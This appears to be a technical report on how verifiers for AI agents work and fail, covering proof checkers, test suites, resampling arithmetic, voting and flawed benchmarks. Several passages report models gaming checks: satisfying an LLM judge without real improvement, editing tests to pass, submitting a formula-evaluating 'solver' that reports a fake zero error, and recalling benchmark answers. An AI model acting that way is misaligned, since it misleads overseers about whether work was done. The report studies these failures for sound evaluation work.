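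The FALCON system uses a model to write attacks but not to predict the correct result. It runs each attack and records the trace. It then applies fixed rules to detect a crash or signs of 21 kinds of security violation, and uses a model to judge the trace only when the rules are inconclusive. The attacks need checking too, because an attack script can replace the function it is supposed to test or carry out the forbidden operation itself. In one set of experiments, FALCON rejected about 11% of the attacks for such reasons.

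Le and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini revise programs over five rounds, using feedback from one of four verifiers. Hidden tests checked whether the programs both worked and were secure. The table shows changes from the first round to the last, in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Programs that the verifier called secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
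| CodeQL, which applies fixed rules to source code | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model judging source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Tests and expected outputs written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With the model judge, the coding model learned to satisfy the judge without making more programs pass the hidden tests. The judge's verdicts alone showed a 16-point improvement. Running code didn't guarantee a useful verdict either, because the model that wrote full tests also had to predict the right outputs, and any wrong predictions made the feedback wrong too.

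The researchers were testing their own system, FALCON, and its advantage was smaller on realistic work. When they added it to agents that edit whole repositories, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard rose by three to five percentage points, to at most 25%.

### LLM-Modulo: a model proposes and outside critics decide

In LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, the loop between the model and its outside critics works as follows:

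1. The model receives a problem and proposes a plan.
2. Several critics examine the plan. Some check whether it is correct, while others check matters of style or preference.
3. A controller collects the objections and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until the critics accept one or the budget runs out.

Critics that check correctness must be sound, meaning they never accept an invalid plan. Language models can critique style and help people write the formal description that a plan checker needs, but people have to confirm that the description is right.

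Sound critics can reject bad plans, but they can't guarantee that the model will ever propose a valid one. Early results with GPT-4, now dated, varied widely. In Blocks World, which involves restacking blocks in a given order, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds of feedback from a plan checker. In Logistics, which involves delivering parcels by truck and aeroplane, it solved 70%. But when the researchers replaced the familiar words in Blocks World with unrelated ones, it solved only about 10%, although the underlying problems and the checker's rules were the same.

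A recent system for chip design uses a similar loop to avoid running a slow tool repeatedly. *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging* (Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes scripts for OpenROAD, an open-source program for laying out chips. Most failures come from missing steps, such as when a script uses part of a design before obtaining it from the database. The system makes a graph of the objects that the task needs and the order in which the script must obtain them. It checks each script's syntax, agreement with the graph, and commands. A language model then judges whether the script does the whole task. The system runs OpenROAD only once, after these checks.

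On single-step tasks, 82.5% of its scripts worked, compared with 76.0% for an agent that ran OpenROAD, read the errors and tried again. That agent averaged 1.77 runs per task. Jayasuriya and colleagues say their system more than halved the total number of runs, from 248 to 120, but these totals imply about 140 tasks for the other agent and 120 for theirs. The pass rates may therefore also come from different sets of tasks.

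Of the scripts that passed every check, 20% still failed in OpenROAD. An extra filter reduced the failure rate to 6.7% by rejecting scripts with unfamiliar commands, unstable repairs or many unchecked calls. Such a filter can also reject scripts that would have worked, so a team should count those before adopting it.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Coding agents often write their own tests while they fix a bug, and these tests can repeat the agent's mistakes. If an agent misreads "03/04/2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April, it might write a function that returns 4 March and a test that expects 4 March. The test would pass, because running it only checks that the function's output matches the answer the agent chose.

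Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined whether the tests agents write help them solve issues. Six models attempted SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from real Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 84% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 98% and solved 63.4%. Agents ran their tests an average of 6.5 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.8 times on issues they solved, probably because hard issues lead to more attempts.

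The researchers reran four models with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files, because comparing different models can't show what the tests contribute. Across the models, the agents started or stopped writing these files on 37% to 93% of issues. The number of solved issues changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. For three of the models, however, the prompt substantially changed the number of model calls or tokens.

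This doesn't show that agents can do without testing, because the study counted only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. An agent could still run the project's own tests or try out its code with a short command. The test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them, which suggests that agents use them largely to explore how the code behaves. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a benefit of one or two percentage points.

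Tests may help more when the scaffold uses them for a specific purpose. In *SWE-Doctor* (2026), an agent writes tests that reproduce the reported bug, and the system uses run-time behavior to diagnose it. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the system solved an average of 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more issues than two simpler agents. It cost $0.64 per issue, compared with $0.52 and $0.40 for the other two. The system's own developers ran the evaluation, and the gain could owe as much to the diagnosis as to the tests. Still, a test that reproduces a bug has an advantage over most tests that agents write for themselves, because it must fail before the repair, which shows that it can detect something.

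Teams can check other tests in a similar way, by deliberately breaking the code and seeing whether the tests fail. This is called mutation testing, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses it to grade the tests that models write. Stronger models wrote fewer tests, but these were more precise and better at catching broken code. The number of tests an agent writes is therefore a poor measure of how well it has checked its work.

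### What a Lean proof certifies

A proof checker gives the strongest verdict in the table, but only about a formal statement. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, even if the only error is a wrong sign. Readers can therefore know that the formal statement holds without trusting the author or following the argument.

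On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The rest had only an ordinary written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain errors.

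One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

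A result without a Lean proof can still be correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding them will take specialists a long time. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

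Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model translates it into Lean but forgets to require that the second number be prime. The result is easy to prove, since every even number above 2 is 2 plus another number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader would believe that the model had proved Goldbach's conjecture. Some mistakes are harder to see. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean.

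This matters more when the same model writes both the proof and the formal statement. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs. The model itself translated the arguments into Lean, according to the company's statement in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Lean also can't show that a result is new. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

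Formalisation no longer has to be the slowest part of the work. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). People can then spend their time checking the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, for example, the organisers review each new problem before adding it, and a program checks the submitted proofs.

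## How much checking helps: the arithmetic and the measurements

How much a verifier helps depends on what the agent does after a rejection. The agent may fix an error the verifier caught, or spoil correct work after a false alarm. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives a formula for weighing these outcomes.

### One check after every step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the scaffold checks every step before the agent goes on. Four rates describe the checking:

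- the catch rate c, the share of wrong steps that the verifier rejects
- the repair rate r, the share of these rejected steps that the agent then fixes
- the false-alarm rate f, the share of correct steps that the verifier rejects
- the damage rate b, the share of false alarms after which the agent's needless correction spoils the step

A correct step goes wrong only if the verifier raises a false alarm and the agent then does damage, so it survives with probability 1 − fb. A wrong step becomes right with probability cr. The chance that a step is right after checking is therefore

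p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

and the chance that all n steps are right rises or falls from p^n to (p′)^n. The table applies the formula to an agent that gets 95% of its steps right.

| Checking | c | r | f | b | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 95.0% | 60% |
| Catches and repairs most errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | | 99.05% | 91% |
| Catches few errors, no false alarms | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | | 95.75% | 65% |
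| Catches few errors, some false alarms | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.0% | 39% |

In the last row, checking repairs 0.75% of all steps and ruins 4.75%, so the agent would do better with no verifier. Checking helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb.

With the last row's catch, repair and damage rates, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below 1.6%. The condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to spoil. Assuming again that half of the false alarms do damage, even a verifier with c = r = 0.9 has to keep its false-alarm rate below 8.5% if the agent is right on 95% of steps, and below 0.16% if it is right on 99.9%.

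When there are no false alarms, checking reduces the error rate per step from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − cr). With c = r = 0.9, 19% of the errors remain, so the agent can do tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success. With c = 0.2 and r = 0.75, 85% remain, and tasks can be only about 18% longer. Because c and r are multiplied, a verifier that catches every error adds nothing to the success rate if the agent can't repair any of them. Such a verifier may still be useful, since the agent can report a failure instead of delivering wrong work.

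The formula relies on the same simplifications as p^n and also treats the four rates as constant. Running the same check twice would usually help less than the formula predicts, because the errors left after the first check are the ones the verifier tends to miss.

### What a checking loop added to one commercial agent

Dastidar is the chief executive of Leni, which sells an AI business analyst, and the study evaluates the company's own product. The study's main test was the verified version of SpreadsheetBench, which has 400 workbook-editing tasks. A task counts as solved only if every cell in the answer area is right.

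The agent uses Claude Opus 4.6 to edit the workbook through a software library that can write formulas but can't calculate them. LibreOffice, a free office program, then recalculates the workbook. A small model that Leni trained for this purpose compares the results with the task. If it finds a discrepancy, Opus has up to two rounds to try to correct it.

The agent solved 91.25% of the tasks, 11.0 percentage points more than Opus 4.6 by itself. The checking loop accounted for 1.5 points of this gain, or six tasks, and the prompt and the rest of the scaffold accounted for the other 9.5. The score for Opus by itself came from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where the model had a three-line prompt, so the 11.0-point gain is relative to a very simple setup.

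Dastidar also counted the verifier's decisions on the 397 tasks where the loop ran. The workbook contained an error in 40 of these tasks. The verifier flagged eight of those 40 workbooks and none of the 357 correct ones, and Opus repaired six of the eight. The catch rate was therefore 0.20 (8/40) and the repair rate 0.75 (6/8). The last two rows of the table above use these rates, but the false-alarm and damage rates in the last row are only illustrative.

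The verifier raised no false alarms on 357 correct workbooks, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Even if the rate were 1% and every false alarm ruined a workbook, the loop would gain 1.5 points and lose about 0.9. However, the study also reports that 26 tasks went to a second round because the agent had changed its output in the first, although the verifier had flagged only eight. If false alarms prompted some of the other changes, the rate isn't zero.

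Dastidar points out that the measured gain matches the formula's prediction, which it must, because the rates come from the same counts as the gain: 40/397 × 8/40 × 6/8 = 6/397. A real test would estimate the rates on one set of tasks and predict the gain on another.

The counts are more useful for deciding what to improve. If the verifier had caught all 40 errors and Opus had still repaired three quarters of them, the loop would have rescued 24 more tasks. If Opus had instead repaired every error the verifier did catch, the loop would have rescued only two more.

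When the model that had edited the workbook also did the comparison, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. Dastidar concludes that the checker should be independent of the model that did the work. The evidence on self-review makes this plausible, but the difference is only four tasks, from single runs. The small model was also trained for the job, so its advantage may come from training rather than independence. Testing a general-purpose model from another company as the checker would help separate the two explanations.

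These rates describe whole tasks, so they can't be applied to single steps. Suppose c = r = 0.9 again and the agent gets 95% of its steps right. Over 100 steps, checking each step gives a 38% chance of success. Checking only the finished task appears to give 81%, but that is because the calculation assumes that one repair can fix all the errors. A 100-step task would contain about five errors on average, so the repair rate for whole tasks would probably be much lower than 0.9.

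The formula also predicts that checking each step matters more on longer tasks, but the study doesn't confirm this. On GAIA, where tasks can require many tool calls, Leni's checking loop added about one percentage point. This gain is uncertain because the score without the loop was an internal estimate.

### Trying again until something passes

An agent can also discard rejected work and start again until something passes. Suppose 30% of its attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept 300 right ones and 70 wrong ones, so 81% of the accepted work would be right. If q is the share of attempts that are right and e is the rate at which wrong ones pass, accepted work is right with probability

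q / (q + (1 − q)e).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. Further attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make the accepted work any more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with right work after at most N attempts. Writing s = q + (1 − q)e for the chance that an attempt passes, it is

(q/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

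| Maximum attempts | Right work delivered | Wrong work delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 2 | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| 5 | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 81% | 19% | 0% |

For 99% of its accepted work to be right, this agent would need a verifier that passes only 0.4% of wrong attempts. If the verifier never passes a wrong attempt, as with a proof checker given a correct formal statement, every accepted attempt is right.

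False alarms lower the limit too. If the verifier rejected half of the right attempts but still passed 10% of the wrong ones, only 68% of accepted work would be right. More attempts can fully make up for false alarms only if the verifier never passes a wrong attempt.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first argued that false passes limit resampling, however large the budget. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of programming exercises. They accepted programs that passed the exercises' original tests, then used much larger test suites to check which accepted programs were right.

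Programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often than those accepted from stronger ones. For some weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so even unlimited attempts couldn't bring them up to the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o. The models are old, but the argument depends only on the error rates.

### Why later successes are less trustworthy

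The formula above assumes that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, an agent solves most easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mainly hard ones, where wrong attempts are common.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values from tests of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The language model gets 87% of attempts right on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones. The verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. The share eventually falls to 37%, the figure for hard tasks alone.

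When the agent should stop depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If delivering a wrong program does C times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if an accepted program would be right with a probability above C/(1 + C). In the example, when the harm equals the good, the threshold is 50% and the agent should stop after two attempts. When the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80% and the agent should make only one attempt. At ten times, the threshold is 91%, so a team shouldn't use this model for the job. These results assume that attempts cost nothing to run.

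In the experiments, when wrong programs were weighted four times as heavily as right ones, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly, and more attempts were worthwhile when errors were given little weight.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts reviewed solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, they judged more of them wrong on problems that had needed more samples. Language-model judges underestimated how many were wrong.

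After a failed attempt, an agent can read the error message, which may raise its chance of success on the next attempt. The limit still applies, but with a higher q. But an agent stuck on a misunderstanding may gain nothing from the message, and further attempts then only give its wrong work more chances to pass the check.

### Later measurements of resampling

Iyengar, of Microsoft Research India, tested these ideas on other researchers' published data. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in line with ability, probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs.

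Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues' main result is about the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar's is about the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which rises. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs in the first place. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of its programs right and the strong one 90%. With the false-pass rates above, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

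A team therefore needs to measure its verifier again whenever it upgrades the model. If the verifier gives scores, the team can partly correct for the change by adjusting the pass mark, but ordinary tests have no pass mark to adjust. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models. When Iyengar set the mark separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 did.

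Calculating from the average success rate also overstates the benefit of more attempts. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 27% of its attempts. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

A verifier can also lower the success rate when the agent has only one attempt. Iyengar examined an agent that fixes software issues, with a language model estimating the probability that each patch was correct. The agent solved 32.5% of the issues in one attempt without filtering, but only 25.1% when it submitted just the patches rated at least 50% likely to be correct, because the verifier rejected some correct ones. The lower rate may be acceptable if a wrong patch would do enough harm. When more attempts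 were available, stricter filtering worked better.

Iyengar recommends measuring these rates on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how to spend a budget. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses the measurements to choose the model, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On new tasks, the best version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one setting. Iyengar both designed and tested SPLIT, and the results depend on the trial tasks resembling the real ones.

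### Asking more than one judge

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote would reject most wrong answers. Iyengar tested this using eight language models' verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each check used either one verdict or the majority of nine, with judges picked at random.

On the MATH-500 problems, a single verdict accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, and a majority vote of nine verdicts accepted 53.4%. The share of right answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra verdicts changed final success by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on how many answers the judges had to choose from. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. When judges share a mistake like this, a majority vote makes the mistake more certain.

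On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same judges made fewer of the same mistakes. With nine verdicts instead of one, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 answers to choose from, final success rose by 4.8 points.

With many attempts available, extra verdicts make accepted work less trustworthy when they raise the acceptance of wrong work by a larger factor than the acceptance of right work. For a task on which the model gets a share q of attempts right, if T is the share of right work accepted and F the share of wrong work, accepted work is right with probability

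qT / (qT + (1 − q)F),

so only the ratio F/T matters. On MATH-500, nine verdicts multiplied F by 1.052 and T by 1.026, which is slightly harmful. On GPQA, they multiplied F by 0.75 and T by 1.07.

### Voting on each small step

An agent can also choose its actions by voting, without a verifier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built mainly at Cognizant's AI lab that divides a task into very small steps. For each step, MAKER repeatedly asks a language model for an answer until one answer has k more votes than any other.

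The calculation takes a bad case in which the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the right answer wins, it has exactly k more votes than the wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. Since every winning sequence has such a counterpart, the right answer wins with probability

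p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance that all s steps are right.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Without voting, a model that gets 99% of moves right would have practically no chance of getting them all right. A margin of three votes raises that chance to about 34%, and a margin of four raises it to about 99%. Each extra vote in the margin makes an error on a step about 99 times less likely.

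The expected number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), so a margin of four requires about 4.3 million calls to the model, and a margin of three about 3.2 million. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a margin of eight, even a model that was right on 90% of moves would have a 98% chance of completing the puzzle.

In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini completed the puzzle without error, with a margin of three. Its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 when its answers were short. At exactly one in 1,000, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

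Each call to the model contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move. The model only had to apply this rule, which a short ordinary program could also do. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether a model could carry out a very long procedure without error.

MAKER also depends on small steps. If the model had to produce a long block of moves before each vote, its answers would rarely match. At p = 0.99, the formula for expected cost implies that voting on blocks of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much.

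Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any particular wrong one at every step. Suppose the model misreads one position, giving the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. The wrong move would win 77% of the time with a margin of three votes, and 98% with a margin of ten. One such step could ruin a run of a million steps, even if the model's average accuracy was excellent.

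Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. But the full run contained some unusually hard steps, including one that took 18 votes. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

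MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because a model often produced such answers when its reasoning had gone wrong. The same filter rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice. This filter was a small executable check, but no program checked whether a move was right.

In a separate experiment on multiplication, GPT-4.1 mini also had to divide the task into parts. The system voted on how to divide each problem, solve the parts and combine the results. With enough votes, it got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is limited evidence that such a system can find its own steps, because multiplication divides naturally into smaller calculations.

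Many agent tasks are harder to vote on. In the Hanoi run, votes counted together only if they matched exactly, but two correct repairs to the same program may share hardly any code. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to group equivalent answers, but the vote would then depend on that grouping, which can also be wrong.

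## When work passes the check and is still wrong

Suppose the coding agent's fix for the nightly import passes every test, but the import times out again that night. The scaffold may have run the tests on last week's copy of the code, or on the right copy but with ten records when the real import has a million. Or the agent may have edited the test so that it always passes. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same three failures in the programs that check a model's answers during training, as failures of execution reliability, specification adequacy and verifier integrity. A team needs to know which failure occurred, because rerunning a check doesn't help if it tests the wrong thing, and a better test doesn't help if the agent can edit it.

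### Checks that don't run properly

A verifier can return a verdict without examining the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test suite that times out on an overloaded machine, a style check that runs on an outdated copy of the code, and a judge model that receives only part of a change. A timeout usually looks like a rejection, so the agent may try to fix code that was already correct. The other two faults can also produce a false pass.

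The usual sign of an unreliable check is that its result changes when somebody repeats it on the same code. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 open-source Java projects in which developers had rerun 3.2% of their automatic builds without changing the code. The outcome changed for 68% of the rerun builds. Developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect, so the share of all builds whose outcome would change is probably far lower.

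Such faults can also make a model look weak. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents restore software that no longer ran and rebuild engineering programs from written specifications. One model, GLM-5.3 flash, at first produced no code. Its longest turns took up to half an hour, but the scaffold timed out after about six minutes without output. After the researchers fixed this and another fault in the set-up, the model passed 7 of the 13 rebuilding tasks. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it also had to fix its evaluation framework, and that it then tested its set-up by reproducing scores OpenAI had published.

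Jarmak recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for cases where the scaffold can't show that the verifier ran on the intended code. The scaffold then repeats the check instead of asking the agent for another repair. It should also store each verdict with the exact versions of the code and the verifier, because even a small later change can invalidate a pass.

The record has to include every rerun. Suppose a wrong patch passes an unstable test by luck 20% of the time. A scaffold that runs the test up to five times and stops at the first pass will accept the patch 67% of the time.

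### Tests that reject correct work

A test can run correctly and still require something that wasn't in the task description. The best-documented examples come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which grade the agent's patch with hidden tests from the original software projects. Developers wrote many of these tests to check a particular fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail them.

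OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a specific implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a correct patch without a function of that name failed immediately. In another 26, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One issue described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

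The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated earlier.

Overly strict tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't explicitly requested in the issue. The model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes, and the model correctly recalled which version introduced the parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

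In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five engineers separately reviewed each one.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
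|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% | 34% |
| Share with tests that accept incomplete work | Not reported | 4.1% | 9.4% |

Most of the Pro benchmark's faults can also cause correct work to fail, because the tests are too strict, requirements are missing or instructions are misleading. An independent audit described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

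Liu and colleagues had the same problem with their own tests. While building and auditing their benchmark, they found 28 defects in its verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. False passes may be more common than these counts suggest, because researchers have a reason to investigate an unexpected failure but may not notice an undeserved pass.

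Running the original solution through the tests won't reveal whether they are too strict, because the tests were made to fit that solution. Liu and colleagues therefore also solved each case by the method that the specification prescribed and measured the error. They found four pass marks that the prescribed method couldn't reach. They also looked for models that agreed with one another but not with the reference answer. In one case, the verifier had rejected identical foreign-currency figures from three models because the reference used a scale factor missing from the specification. Such agreement is a reason to check the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In another case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right.

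### Tests that accept wrong work

The 4.1% and 9.4% in the table may be too low because the filter that chose tasks for review relied partly on records of failed attempts. A task whose tests accept everything produces few failed attempts.

Scores on SWE-bench Pro also suggest that models pass many broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. That model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. In some of these, weak tests may have accepted an incomplete fix. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what a strict test required.

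The most serious defect Liu and colleagues found was in a task to write a program that simulates fluid flow. Such programs normally divide space into a grid and calculate the flow from cell to cell. One submission had only 134 lines and no grid. The specification included formulas for the answers, and the submission evaluated those instead. It also reported a fixed value of zero for an error measure that a real solver would have to calculate. It failed at first only because one of its outputs had the wrong name. When the researchers corrected the name, it passed every check.

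The verifier relied on the error the program reported instead of calculating it from the output. In an earlier version of the study, Liu and colleagues claimed that passing this task proved a model could write a real flow solver, but they withdrew the claim. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the task didn't require one.

The other false pass came from a badly chosen pass mark. To pass a chip-design task, agents had to get at least 90% of the designs right, so 12 correct designs out of 13 earned full marks even when a proof showed that the thirteenth was wrong. A percentage pass mark makes sense for approximate measurements, but not where a single failure proves an error.

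Changing the task slightly can expose some shortcuts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe a study in which models had to infer a general rule from examples, but some models listed the answer for each example instead. A verifier that tested only those examples accepted the list. The researchers also tested the answers on logically equivalent versions of the task, where a real rule still works but a memorised list fails.

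Security flaws are especially easy to miss, because ordinary tests rarely use hostile inputs. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 security-related Python tasks. They checked whether each patch parsed and passed the available functional tests. They then scanned it for insecure code, scored how easily someone could exploit it, and manually reviewed the patches that either security check flagged. In one task, the original program built a system command from user input, which let an attacker insert commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input.

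The researchers confirmed 170 such patches in 1,030 runs, or 17%. The share among patches that passed the tests must be at least as high, because some patches failed them. In 48% of the 170, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 31% it had introduced a new weakness, and in 21% its protection was inadequate. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models, so the rate is weak evidence about today's agents. Bai and colleagues also report that reviewing agents failed to stop the confirmed cases. The reviewers' failure rate can't be calculated from these cases, because they exclude any flaws the reviewers caught and corrected.

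### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Even a correct patch may be unsuitable for the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined how often this happens. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the others as rejected.

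The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so some disagreement is normal. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

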